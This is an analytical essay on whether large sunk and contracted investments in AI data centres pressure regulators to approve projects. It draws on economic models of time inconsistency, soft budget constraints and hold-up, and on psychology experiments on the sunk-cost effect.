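# How Sunk Investment Commitments Pressure Regulators Toward Approving AI Deployment

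## The claim and what would have to be true

Since 2025 companies and governments have committed very large sums to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for data centres and the chips and power plants they need. Officials still have to approve or reject many of these projects, often after spending has begun. The claim is that officials will hesitate to refuse a project once billions have been spent on it, and will accept risks to the public that would have led them to reject the same project before any money was spent.

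Stated in full, the claim is a chain:

1. A company or a government announces a commitment.
2. It spends a good part of the money.
3. Jobs, savings and officials' reputations come to depend on the project.
4. Refusal becomes costly for whoever has to decide.
5. The decision changes. The official approves what they would otherwise have refused, or asks for less in return.
6. The public is less safe as a result.

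Each step in the claim must be true, and each needs its own evidence. Company accounts can show how much a developer has spent, but showing that the spending changed an official's decision requires some idea of what the same official would have decided on the same file if the developer had spent nothing. Even a changed decision may do no harm, either because the project was safe all along or because the official attached conditions that dealt with the danger.

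Dependence on AI investment is fairly easy to document. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that much of the "private" credit behind data centres is the public's money, since the lenders invest for retirement accounts, life insurers and pension funds. Politicians also tie their reputations to this investment. In 2025, Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro boasted that Amazon's plan to build $20 billion of AI infrastructure was the largest private investment in the state's history.

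It is much less certain that dependence makes refusal politically damaging, because approval can be damaging too. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Shapiro later signed an executive order that put stringent new requirements on data-centre developers, while his election opponent campaigned on halting data centres altogether. In a June poll by Echelon Insights, only 27% of voters said they would support a data centre in their community, fewer than for any other project in the poll, including a nuclear power plant. Where support is this low, an elected official may risk less by refusing.

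A governor boasts about the investment, but an engineer at a state environmental agency may be the one who signs the air permit. The governor's embarrassment can alter the engineer's judgment only through a budget, an appointment, an instruction, or the engineer's own guess about what the governor wants. The links in this causal chain also need not come in order. A politician who stands beside an executive at an announcement has a reputation at stake immediately, before construction begins.

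### The basic terms

A sunk cost is money already spent that the investor cannot recover. If a data centre cost $10 billion and could be sold for $4 billion, the sunk cost is $6 billion. An investment commitment is a broader term for money promised to a project, whether the investor has only announced it, signed a contract for it or already paid it. Approval means any official decision that lets an AI system, its infrastructure or its developer go ahead, including a decision to delay or drop a rule.

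Regulatory capture means that a regulator's decisions come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 statement that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Sunk-cost pressure is different from capture, though both can produce the same lenient decision. An official who has never met a lobbyist may still approve a half-built plant for fear of laying off two thousand electricians. Capture also doesn't always mean leniency. Dickinson's concern is that large technology companies will shape strict-looking rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

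### Where the decisions are

Few countries license AI models before release. China comes closest, since providers of public chatbots there must register them with the internet regulator first. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but doesn't require them to get permission before release. In the United States, Ramzanali was still proposing in March 2026 that Congress create an agency to regulate AI and digital markets.

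Regulators therefore seldom make a single yes-or-no decision on a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the way a drug regulator does on a drug. Evidence of the pressure has to come from the decisions around the model: permits for sites and power plants, export licences for chips, consents for a company to change its legal form, and lawmakers' postponement of rules.

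These decisions bear on AI safety to very different degrees. An air permit for gas engines concerns local air quality. An official who grants it too easily may do real harm, but is never asked to consider whether the model trained on that site is dangerous. Evidence of pressure on permits is therefore only indirect evidence about AI safety, through the extra computing power that the permits allow. Postponing a rule on the models themselves bears on safety much more directly.

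### Announced, contracted and spent money

Headlines about AI investment mix three kinds of money that differ in how firmly they bind anyone.

Money that has only been announced is less binding than money that has been contracted for or spent. OpenAI and its partners presented the Stargate project at the White House in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan for American data centres. Eighteen months later, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), they had yet to prove that the plan could become infrastructure on that scale. Parts of it are being built. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* ranks the Stargate campus at Abilene first among $89.5 billion of data centres under active construction in Texas, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes another site under construction, with chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. The partners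 can still drop any part of the $500 billion that nobody has yet contracted for or spent, though with some embarrassment. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing a revision of its capacity plans for 2027 after the US elections of November 2026.

*SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026) reports that SpaceX announced more than $74 billion for campuses in Arizona and Texas before it had a county permit, a power contract or the result of a local tax vote. Both sites face public votes on 9 December 2026. Little spending beyond land and grid work is due before then, so if officials feel pressure to approve the campuses, it comes mostly from the promised investment.

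The famous totals come from contracted money. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg tally, which found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026. About $1.3 trillion of it is for leases that have not begun and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The companies report these figures in different ways, and some of the money is unrelated to data centres. Still, newspapers that counted other sets of companies reached similar totals. The Financial Times found nearly $1.5 trillion of purchase commitments and about as much in leases at six companies, and the Wall Street Journal found about $3 trillion at nine.

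None of this money has been paid yet. A company may sign a lease years before the building is ready, and the future payments can stay off the balance sheet until the lease "commences", as btw.media explains in Meta's case. The sums also grow quickly. Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contracts at the end of March, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of its filing for that date. By the end of September the figure was $454.52 billion, according to Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026).

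Meta's and Alphabet's filings allow a rough estimate of how much of the contracted money a company could still avoid paying. The Meta figures below come from that September filing and from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on it. The Alphabet sums come from Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), which took them from the company's filing for the same date, and the terms come from Alphabet's filing for June (Alphabet, 2026).

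| Obligation at 30 September 2026 | Sum | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: cloud capacity, energy, hardware and other contracts | $454.5 billion | None; Meta classes them as non-cancelable |
| Meta: leases not yet begun | $355.7 billion | Varies with the lease; some have a short first term and options to renew |
| Meta: reserve purchase of cloud capacity | up to $14.7 billion | Shrinks if the provider sells the capacity to someone else |
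| Alphabet: purchase commitments | $924.4 billion | Little; where terms vary, the sum includes only the minimum |
| Alphabet: leases not yet begun | $130.5 billion | None during the non-cancelable term |
| Alphabet: backstops and guarantees for other companies' sites | $98.5 billion | Alphabet can end backstops with a termination payment, under set conditions |

The clearly flexible part of Meta's total is under 2%. Even an apparent exit can be expensive. Meta's lease on Hyperion, a giant data centre in Louisiana, runs for four years from 2029, with options to extend to twenty. But Meta has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves before the twenty years are over, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026).

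A contract that a company cannot cancel is close to a sunk cost for the company, but much less so for society. If an official refuses a site next year, Meta will still owe its suppliers, but somebody else can use the chips and electricity. Meta's $14.7 billion clause works on this principle. An official who counts the whole contract as wasted by a refusal therefore errs in the company's favour. The trillions are also spread over many sites and up to thirty years, so no single permit puts more than a small part of them at risk.

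At the companies with the largest contracts, money already spent is the smallest of these sums. Alphabet's capital spending was $80.6 billion in the first half of 2026, while its outstanding purchase commitments and similar obligations were $811.0 billion at the end of June. In *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, Morales (2026) put the large companies' combined spending to date above $1 trillion in July and expected $745 billion for 2026 alone. The companies cannot cancel what they have already spent, but how much of it is sunk depends on what the buildings and chips would fetch from another user. Ramzanali's proposal that the government turn stranded data centres into a public cloud assumes that the centres would still have some use after their owners gave up on them.

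### Rival explanations

If officials approve a project after a company has spent heavily on it, at least four things other than the spending could explain the decision.

The company may have lobbied for the approval. Axios describes OpenAI as aggressively courting state and local officials, and Meta has announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in communities where it owns or plans data centres. Lobbying is hard to separate from sunk investment as an explanation, because a company that has already spent billions has more reason to lobby, and lobbying may be how the investment affects the decision. It is a separate explanation only if a company with equal access that had not yet spent anything would have got the same decision.

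Officials may approve AI deployment because of rivalry with China rather than sunk investment. A government that believes it is in a race will favour whatever speeds up its own frontier AI, whether or not the project is already partly built. The two explanations predict different decisions on export licences for chips. A manufacturer that has built up stock for Chinese buyers stands to gain from approval, while rivalry with China is a reason to refuse, so the decision shows which consideration weighed more.

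The benefits may also be real. Investors put large sums into projects they expect to be valuable, and approving valuable projects is part of an official's job. This explanation is the hardest to separate from the claim, because sunk investment can change the correct decision. Suppose a plant will bring $10 billion of benefits and cost $8 billion to build. Before work starts, an official who weighs costs against benefits can accept at most $2 billion of expected harm to the public. Once the owner has spent an unrecoverable $6 billion, finishing the plant costs only $2 billion more, so the same official can correctly accept up to $8 billion of harm. The tolerance for harm has risen by exactly the amount sunk. Economists discuss such reversals as time inconsistency, and they call the opposite danger, that governments will impose worse terms on investors who can no longer leave, the problem of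 hold-up. This reasoning cannot excuse a softer reading of a statute after construction has begun if the statute sets a fixed safety standard and leaves no room for weighing costs.

Finally, the officials may think that the rules were bad. Dickinson argues that lawmakers meet new technologies with wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation, and that general law on fraud, injury and contract can handle most of what AI brings. Someone who holds that view will want to drop an AI rule whether or not anybody has built anything. An official who turned against the rule soon after the investment came is therefore better evidence for the claim than one who already opposed it. Relief that extends to small firms with little invested would also suggest that officials objected to the rule itself.

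Different kinds of evidence can test different parts of the claim. Experiments can isolate the effect of a sunk cost by telling only half the participants that the money has already been spent, while keeping future costs and benefits the same for everyone, but the participants are seldom regulators with careers to lose. Statistics on large numbers of approvals can test the last link, because if pressure lowers the standard for approval, products approved under pressure should cause more problems later. Court files and agency records provide better evidence of motive and timing, but only for individual cases.

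A single case is weak evidence for the claim without a comparison. In November 2026 Texas ended a two-month pause in permits for data-centre gas plants and allowed VoltaGrid, a power company, to install 2,582 megawatts of gas engines at Stargate Frontier, a campus for OpenAI. Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way* that an earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needed and that construction was already well under way. We would expect this sequence if sunk investment had pressured the state to approve the engines, but also if the engines had met the legal standard all along. The state approved about 5 gigawatts of such plants that week, and it would be useful to compare how applicants fared depending on whether they had already broken ground.

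## What economic theory predicts

Suppose a plant costs $10 billion to build, yields $12 billion if it operates, and carries an expected harm to the public of $7 billion (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added together). Before construction, the plant's net value is 12 − 10 − 7 = −$5 billion, so an official who weighs costs against benefits should refuse it. Once the $10 billion is sunk, operating the plant is worth 12 − 7 = $5 billion, so the same official should approve it. As with the half-built plant described earlier, the most harm the official should accept has risen by the amount sunk, here from $2 billion to $12 billion.

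Suppose the investor receives 11 of the 12 and customers receive 1. Building costs the investor 10, so it is profitable on average only if the chance of approval is above 10/11, or about 91%. An investor who knows how the official will reason after construction can be sure of approval, so it builds and gains 1, while society as a whole loses 5. If the official could make a believable promise to refuse, the investor would not build and nobody would lose anything. Even a one-in-ten risk of refusal would deter this investor, but only because the profit margin is thin. An investor who would receive 20 if approved would build whenever the chance of approval was above 50%.

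### Time inconsistency and the sunk cost fallacy

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave this problem its standard form and contributed to their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. In one of their examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a floodplain, but once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People who foresee this build the houses. The best policy to announce is that the floodplain will never be protected, which would keep them away, but this policy is time-inconsistent because carrying it out would be the wrong choice once houses were there. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that, surprisingly, the problem arises even in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler and no conflicting goals.

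If the expected harm from the finished plant were 13, however, operating it would lose 1. An official who approved it anyway, to avoid "wasting" the 10 already spent, would be committing the sunk cost fallacy, a mistake that psychologists study as escalation of commitment.

| Expected harm | Right decision before construction | Right decision after construction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Approve | Approve |
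| Between 2 and 12 | Refuse | Approve |
| Above 12 | Refuse | Refuse |

Better training might stop officials from committing the sunk cost fallacy, but it wouldn't solve time inconsistency, because in the middle range even a perfectly rational official approves the finished plant. Only an arrangement that binds the official before the plant is built can change that.

The middle range narrows if the assets have another use. If another user would pay 6 for the plant, closing it recovers 6, and the most harm the official can accept after construction is 12 − 6 = 6. The official now refuses when the expected harm is 7. The resale value of a data centre's chips and power connection therefore matters for safety as well as for finance.

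A company can also build to loosen a rule. Dijkstra (2002), in *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy*, modelled a polluting firm that chooses its capacity before the government limits its output. Extra capacity makes each unit of output more valuable to the firm. The government weighs that value against the pollution, so it allows a larger plant to produce more. The firm foresees this and builds more than is good for society. For a single plant of fixed size, the firm builds whenever its own gain exceeds the construction cost, but society benefits only if that gain exceeds the construction cost plus the extra pollution damage. The firm therefore builds some plants that leave society worse off.

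Dijkstra illustrates this with Schiphol airport in the Netherlands, which had an annual noise quota in the 1990s. The airport scheduled so many flights that it used up the quota by October. Closing the airport for the rest of the year was not a credible option, so the government tolerated the violation.

This result depends on the government using a limit. If the government taxes output instead, and each further unit does more damage than the last, Dijkstra's firm builds too little because a larger plant brings a higher tax rate. In the opening example, a charge of 7 for the expected harm would cut the investor's return from 11 to 4, which is too little to justify spending 10. The charge is also easier to keep after construction than a ban, because the owner can pay it and still run the plant. The charge works badly if the harm could exceed the owner's total assets, as it might in the worst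 accidents people fear from frontier AI.

### Why bad projects get refinanced

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint in 1979. He was describing centrally planned economies, where state enterprises could count on the government to cover their losses. Most explanations were political, such as the need to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that softness can arise among lenders who care only about profit:

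1. An entrepreneur with no capital asks a bank for one unit. She knows whether her project is good, and will finish in one period, or poor, and will need two. The bank cannot tell.
2. The bank lends. A good project pays off at the end of the first period. A poor one has returned nothing and needs a second unit.
3. The first unit is now sunk, so the bank compares only the second unit with what the finished project will return. If that is 1.5, the project loses money as a whole, because it costs 2, but lending again cuts the bank's loss from 1 to 0.5.
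4. The entrepreneur gains personally from a completed project, for instance in reputation, and loses if the bank stops it. She foresees that the bank will lend again, so she applies even though she knows her project is poor.

The bank would do better if it could commit to stopping poor projects, since their owners would then stay away. Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to split the capital between two banks, with one unit each. The first bank's supervision raises the project's expected return, but that bank has nothing left to lend in the second period. The second bank cannot see how careful the supervision was, and wants a share of the return. The first bank keeps only part of what its supervision earns, so it supervises less. If this lowers the expected return from 1.5 to 0.9, nobody will lend the second unit. The threat to stop is then credible, so only owners of good projects apply.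 Splitting the credit changes which projects get funded only if the expected return is above 1 with one bank and below 1 with two.

An approval has the same structure, with construction as the first unit and the expected harm as the second. An official approves the finished plant if its yield exceeds the expected harm, even if the yield is less than the harm and the construction cost combined.

Concern for everyone affected makes the problem worse. Dewatripont and Maskin consider a public-spirited lender that counts the entrepreneur's private gain as well as the bank's return. Suppose that finishing a poor project requires a further investment of 1 and would bring 0.8 to the bank and 0.4 to the entrepreneur. A commercial bank would stop the project, while the public-spirited lender would finish it because the combined gain of 1.2 exceeds the investment. By the same logic, an official who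 counts the losses of workers and suppliers will find a half-built plant harder to refuse than an official who considers only the danger.

The solution applies less easily to AI regulation. Having two banks makes refusal credible because the first bank takes less care over the project, which leaves it worth less when half-finished. Nobody would want an AI company to take less care so that officials could refuse it more easily. Dewatripont and Maskin also borrow a simpler argument from finance that applies better. A rescue is harder to arrange when more parties have to agree to it, as with a project that needs several independent permits. This holds only if each party has a veto. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) describes a model by the economist David Li in which either the bank or the entrepreneur can insist on refinancing, so sharing the decision makes a rescue more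 likely. A company has a similar advantage if it can appeal over a reluctant agency to a willing minister.

Lenders who cannot refinance poor projects also turn away slow projects that would have been very profitable, and entrepreneurs settle for quick projects with modest profits. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this may be why British and American companies seemed more short-sighted than German and Japanese ones, which relied more on large banks.

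Dewatripont and Maskin's lender would prefer to avoid the soft budget constraint, but *A political economy theory of the soft budget constraint* (Robinson and Torvik, 2009) argues that politicians may want to keep it. Politicians struggle to convince supporters that promised money will arrive after the election, and a bad project can make the promise believable. For example, a project that costs 1 to start and 1 to finish and returns 1.2 loses 0.8 overall, but once it has started, the incumbent gains 0.2 by finishing it. A rival with weaker ties to the beneficiaries would have to spend 1.3 to finish it, and so would abandon it. The beneficiaries therefore have a reason to keep the incumbent in office. A good project would not give them that reason, because any successor would complete it.

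In Robinson and Torvik's model, politicians are more likely to start such projects where office brings large rewards, where voters respond strongly to economic benefits, and where the country is poor or undemocratic. They cite a study of the Dominican Republic, where hundreds of projects begun under President Joaquín Balaguer stalled under Leonel Fernández, and Fernández's unfinished projects stalled under President Mejía. For AI, the theory applies most strongly where politicians disagree about letting a project finish, as in Pennsylvania, where the governor's election opponent campaigned on halting data centres. A half-built campus gives the incumbent no advantage if both sides would approve it.

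### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

Many investors will expect sunk investment to weaken their position with a regulator. A power company cannot take its plant away once it is built, and the regulator sets the price of electricity afterwards. *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackmon and Zeckhauser, 1992) gives an example in which the plant costs 700, each unit of output costs another 10, and the number of units consumers buy is 100 minus the price. At a price of about 18.6, the company just recovers its costs, and consumers gain 3,313, measured as what the electricity is worth to them beyond what they pay. At a price of 10, which covers only the running costs, consumers gain 4,050 and the company loses 700. Because the lower price gives consumers 737 more, which exceeds the company's loss, even a regulator who cares equally about both sides will prefer it once the plant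 exists. The company foresees this and doesn't build, so consumers gain nothing.

Blackmon and Zeckhauser conclude that consumers who cannot bind their regulator do better with one biased towards the industry. With the figures above, consumers would gain about 1,010 even at the full monopoly price of 55, compared with nothing if the plant is never built. A regulator's visible sympathy for an industry may therefore serve to reassure investors, and is weak evidence of capture.

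American utilities faced this exposure with their nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s, when state regulators often ruled that managers had been imprudent and refused to let companies charge customers for part of what they had spent. According to a 1987 federal estimate, these disallowances totaled $2–3 billion and would reach $5–6 billion, or about 6% of the utilities' nuclear investment between 1974 and 1987. Regulators also seem to have responded to public anger over rising rates. From 1976 to 1980, household electricity rates rose 11.5% a year and the real return on new utility plant was −3.4%. From 1982 to 1987, rates rose only 3.9% a year and the return was 6.0%.

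Grajek and Röller (2012) studied more than 70 fixed-line telephone operators in 20 countries over ten years and found that rules requiring network owners to give rivals access reduced investment. They also reported evidence that regulators had a commitment problem.

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift of power from foreign companies to governments, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company digs a mine, it can choose among countries and obtain generous terms. Afterwards the mine cannot move and the risk of finding nothing has passed, so the government can raise taxes, rewrite the contract or take over the mine.

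Hold-up and pressure to approve can occur together, because a regulator who cuts prices or raises taxes still wants the plant to run. Sunk capital makes officials more willing to let a plant operate and also lets them demand more in return. The owner of the finished plant in the opening example would accept any condition costing less than 11 rather than close for good. Suppose safety equipment costing 6 would remove the whole harm of 7. Requiring it after construction raises the net benefit from 5 to 6, but an investor who expected the requirement would not have built, since 11 − 10 − 6 is −5. Counting approvals of half-built projects is therefore not enough to show whether investment has made an official more lenient, because the conditions attached to those approvals may have become stricter.

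Regulators seldom treat investors as harshly as they could, because they want more investment later. Blackmon and Zeckhauser call this future demand a "hostage", and note that it stops protecting investors when an industry stops growing. Many American utilities had overbuilt by the 1980s, so their regulators had little to lose by treating them harshly. AI companies are still planning years of construction, and a state that makes heavy demands on one finished campus may lose the next one. Planned investment is therefore also a reason for leniency, separate from the money already sunk.

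### Defeating a rule by not investing

An official's demand for safety equipment works only if the owner believes the official will enforce it. If the owner doesn't install the equipment, the official must choose between a dangerous plant worth 5 and an idle one worth nothing. Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and Regulatory Hold-up Problems*, analyse rules that are effective only if firms first make an irreversible investment that lowers the cost of compliance. If firms haven't invested by the time the rule is due to take effect, enforcement may be so costly that the government drops the rule. Firms that foresee this have a reason not to invest.

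*Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) finds the pattern in the history of the US Clean Air Act. The government repeatedly delayed the standards in the 1970 act. In 1977, after industry claimed that the standards would shut factories, Congress weakened and postponed them. In 1998 it delayed the first steps of a programme against haze in protected areas by six to nine years. These delays fit the theory, but they would also have happened if the original deadlines had been technically impossible to meet, and a government often has only industry to tell it whether they were.

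Holding out against a regulation works best when firms do it together. Gersbach and Glazer find that an emissions tax may fail to end the holdout, whereas tradeable pollution permits can lead every firm to invest, even if no permits are ever traded. Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose taxing a firm that has not complied and paying the money to a competitor that has. Each firm then has a reason to invest to avoid subsidising the other, but when firms compete purely on price, the scheme leads only one of the two to invest.

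Maskin reports a similar result from a model by Ilya Segal, in which a monopolist chooses not to cut its costs because it expects a government subsidy. In a market with many firms, none can count on a government rescue. Frontier AI has few developers, so it is easier for them all to be unready at the same time.

Sunk investment can also create support for strict regulation, if the money has gone into compliance. The University of Sussex's *Don't punish the pioneers* (2026), which draws on a survey of managers in the German car industry, reports that firms that had invested heavily in electric cars preferred to keep the European Union's planned 2035 ban on selling new combustion-engine cars. Similarly, an AI developer that had already bought the testing and security required by a rule would lose if a delay spared its rivals the expense.

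### A regulator who favours familiar firms

Large investors may also get faster approvals for reasons that have nothing to do with sunk capital or capture. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a drug regulator who doesn't know how dangerous a new product is. The regulator watches harm accumulate in trials according to

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the product's true danger, t is the time spent on the review, and σz(t) is random noise. The longer the review lasts, the better the regulator's estimate of μ becomes.

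Approving a drug satisfies the patients who want it, but the decision is effectively irreversible because a recall will not repair the regulator's reputation if the drug proves dangerous. The regulator therefore waits until the benefit of approval outweighs both the estimated danger and the value of learning more, which is greatest when the regulator knows least.

The regulator knows more about a company that has submitted many products, so it has less to gain by waiting and approves the company's next product sooner. Up to a point, this holds even if the company's safety record is worse than average. The regulator also tends to approve the first drug for a disease faster than later, better ones, because patients with no treatment press hardest for approval. Both effects help large companies, even though the regulator in Carpenter's model gives no weight to a company's size, money or political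 influence.

The companies that have spent most on AI have often dealt with officials most, so fast approvals for them might reflect familiarity alone. A fair test would compare them with companies that officials know equally well but that have spent less. Carpenter's model also suggests how sunk investment could affect safety. He proves that a larger political payoff from approval shortens the expected review of products that eventually pass. If the workers and lenders behind a finished plant press for a decision as patients do, the regulator will stop learning sooner and approve on less evidence.

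### Which way the pressure runs

Sunk capital makes no difference to an official who ignores most of the harm. If the harm of 7 falls mostly on people elsewhere and the official counts only 1 of it, the official will approve the plant even before construction begins, since 12 − 10 − 1 is positive. If the harm falls on local voters, as noise and higher electricity bills do, some of them will support a refusal. The dangers of a frontier AI model could reach people anywhere, so the official who permits its data centre has little local reason to count those dangers.

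Pressure to approve also depends on who loses if the project stops. In the example, the investor receives 11 of the 12 in benefits. If the shareholders live far away, an official who considers only residents weighs a benefit of 1 against a harm of 7, and refuses even a finished plant. Pressure builds only when the loss reaches people the official answers to, through jobs, local taxes or the pension funds that have lent to data centres. It should be strongest where the government has put its own money into the project.

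An investor who has not yet built can threaten to go elsewhere, as SpaceX still can with its planned campuses in Arizona and Texas. After construction, that threat is much weaker, and the company has to rely on officials' reluctance to see the plant stand idle. Blackmon and Zeckhauser thought that making power plants movable would protect their owners but cost far too much. Data centres are already partly movable because the owner can ship the chips to another site. This weakens a government's hold over the company, but it also means society loses less if the government refuses approval.

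Finally, a regulator who expects many more applications has a reason to be firm. Refusing the finished plant costs society 5, and each similar project that the refusal deters saves 5, so, ignoring the delay, refusal is worthwhile if it deters at least two. However, the benefit may come only after the official leaves office, and investors must believe that the successor would also refuse. Maskin admits that the standard models assume that a reputation for toughness fails, without explaining why. Delegating the decision to an independent body is one way to make such a reputation last. But a regulator who wants further investment also needs a reputation for treating investors fairly, and refusing a finished plant may damage that reputation unless the grounds for refusal were public before construction began.

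## Experiments on decision-makers

Approving a finished plant can be rational, but psychologists have tested whether people also continue bad projects just because of past investment.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, reported ten experiments, most of them questionnaires for American college students. In one, students imagined running an airline company that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just begun selling one that was faster and far more economical. The students decided whether to spend the last 10% of the budget. Other groups read that the company had spent nothing so far, or read about a company that was not theirs.

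| Version | Would spend the money |
|---|---|
| Own company, project 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Own company, nothing spent, $1 million plane | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Own company, nothing spent, $10 million plane | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Another company, project 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Another company, nothing spent | 2 of 37 (5%) |

In a further experiment, students given a scenario in which their plane was nearly finished put its chance of financial success at 41%, while those given one in which they had spent nothing said 34%. If officials react the same way, they may believe a half-built project is safer than it is and lower their standard without noticing.

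The comparison is flawed, though, because nobody without a sunk cost was offered the same bargain. Students with a nearly finished project could get a $10 million plane for $1 million, while the others could get a $1 million plane for $1 million or a $10 million plane for $10 million. Some of the 85% may have thought finishing was good value.

A field experiment at Ohio University's theatre avoids this problem. Arkes and Blumer gave discounts to a random selection of the first people who bought season tickets. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, and those who had paid less used 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season, and only 18 people in the final sample had paid full price, so the evidence is modest.

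Another of their results may have little to do with sunk costs. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another, that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more, and that they could go on only one. Of the 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when other students imagined winning a free trip in a radio contest, 44 of 86 still chose the one worth $100. They had paid nothing, so they may have taken the price as a sign of quality.

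### Responsibility for the first decision

Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) made escalation of commitment a research topic. In its experiment, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois made financial decisions for an imaginary company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that someone else had chosen. Everyone then saw whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, while the other three groups gave the chosen division about $8–9 million.

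Staw's explanation was self-justification, meaning that people put in more money because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. A simpler possibility is that students who picked a division may have kept funding it because they still believed in it. They presumably thought it the better one, while many of the students who inherited a choice would have picked the other.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. In FORRT's public database of replications, the record for *Knee-deep in the big muddy* also lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt with a mixed outcome. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025)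 reported partial support. We should therefore be cautious about any argument that officials will defend a project because they approved its first stage.

### How large the effect is

Many more studies support the broader finding that past spending makes people more likely to continue. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 100 samples from research published between 1976 and 2013. It reported each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). The pooled *d* was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). It was 0.44 for the 62 samples about whether to continue a project, the kind of decision closest to a permit. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.44 means that the average person with a sunk cost is more inclined to continue than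 about two-thirds of people without one.

The true effect varied widely across the project studies, even after Roth and colleagues allowed for differences in participants and design. Its standard deviation was about 0.8, nearly twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, sunk costs make people less willing to continue in almost three out of ten settings. Some of the pooled studies also mixed the sunk cost with other influences, such as the appeal of finishing something nearly complete.

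It is unclear how much of this applies to experienced officials. Only three of the samples consisted of non-students who knew economic decision-making well. Non-students seemed to show a smaller effect in project decisions, but the difference could be due to chance. Economic training did not clearly reduce the effect. One study that Roth and colleagues review, by Garland and colleagues (1990), found no sunk-cost effect in petroleum geologists. The geologists were familiar with the kind of decision they faced and had good reason to treat each dry well as information about the next.

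The sunk-cost effect fades with time for a consumer who has bought a ticket. For decisions to continue, however, the effect was larger when a long time separated the first investment from the later one, which is less reassuring for long construction projects.

### Politicians and civil servants

Politicians use sunk costs as an argument. In 1981 Senator Sasser defended the half-built Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway by telling colleagues that stopping so late would waste the money already invested. Arkes and Blumer, who quote him, concede that supporters may have had other motives. But a senator who makes this argument in public probably expects it to persuade people.

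In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In their scenario, a government had put $500 million into a loan programme for small businesses and had got back only $450 million or, in another version, $300 million. The department running the programme wanted another $100 million to extend it for one more year, and projected that it would return this money and recover the whole shortfall. Of 382 politicians, 84% voted for the extension, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens.

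The gap between politicians and citizens was widest in Belgium and Canada, and in Israel it was small enough to be due to chance. Comparing the politicians with citizens of similar age and sex did not remove it. Ideology did not explain it either, since even politicians who opposed government intervention in the economy supported the extension 81% of the time.

Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are more prone than citizens to escalate, but the wording of the task, given in the paper's supporting materials, leaves room for doubt. Anyone who believed the department's projection should have voted yes, because $100 million would bring back $150 million or $300 million within a year. No group considered the same offer without an earlier loss, so we don't know how many would have accepted it anyway. A larger loss didn't increase support either. Among politicians, support was 86%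 after a loss of $50 million and 81% after a loss of $200 million, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians were clearly more willing than citizens to give a disappointing programme more money, but they may just have trusted official forecasts more.

The experiment also provides evidence on whether publicity makes it harder to back out. Half the participants read that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote. Politicians in this group were, if anything, slightly less likely to support the programme, at 81% compared with 86%.

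There is less evidence on civil servants. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) found that staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development were more willing to continue a project when more of its budget had been spent. However, such a project also needs less money to finish, so their willingness may be partly sound reasoning.

### Someone else's money

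In most of these experiments, the person deciding whether to continue made the earlier investment, at least in imagination, or speaks for the organisation that made it. A regulator usually judges a project that a company has paid for. Approving the project doesn't require the regulator to invest money, but it does expose the public to risk. None of the tasks above asked anyone to accept a risk to other people in order to save an investment.

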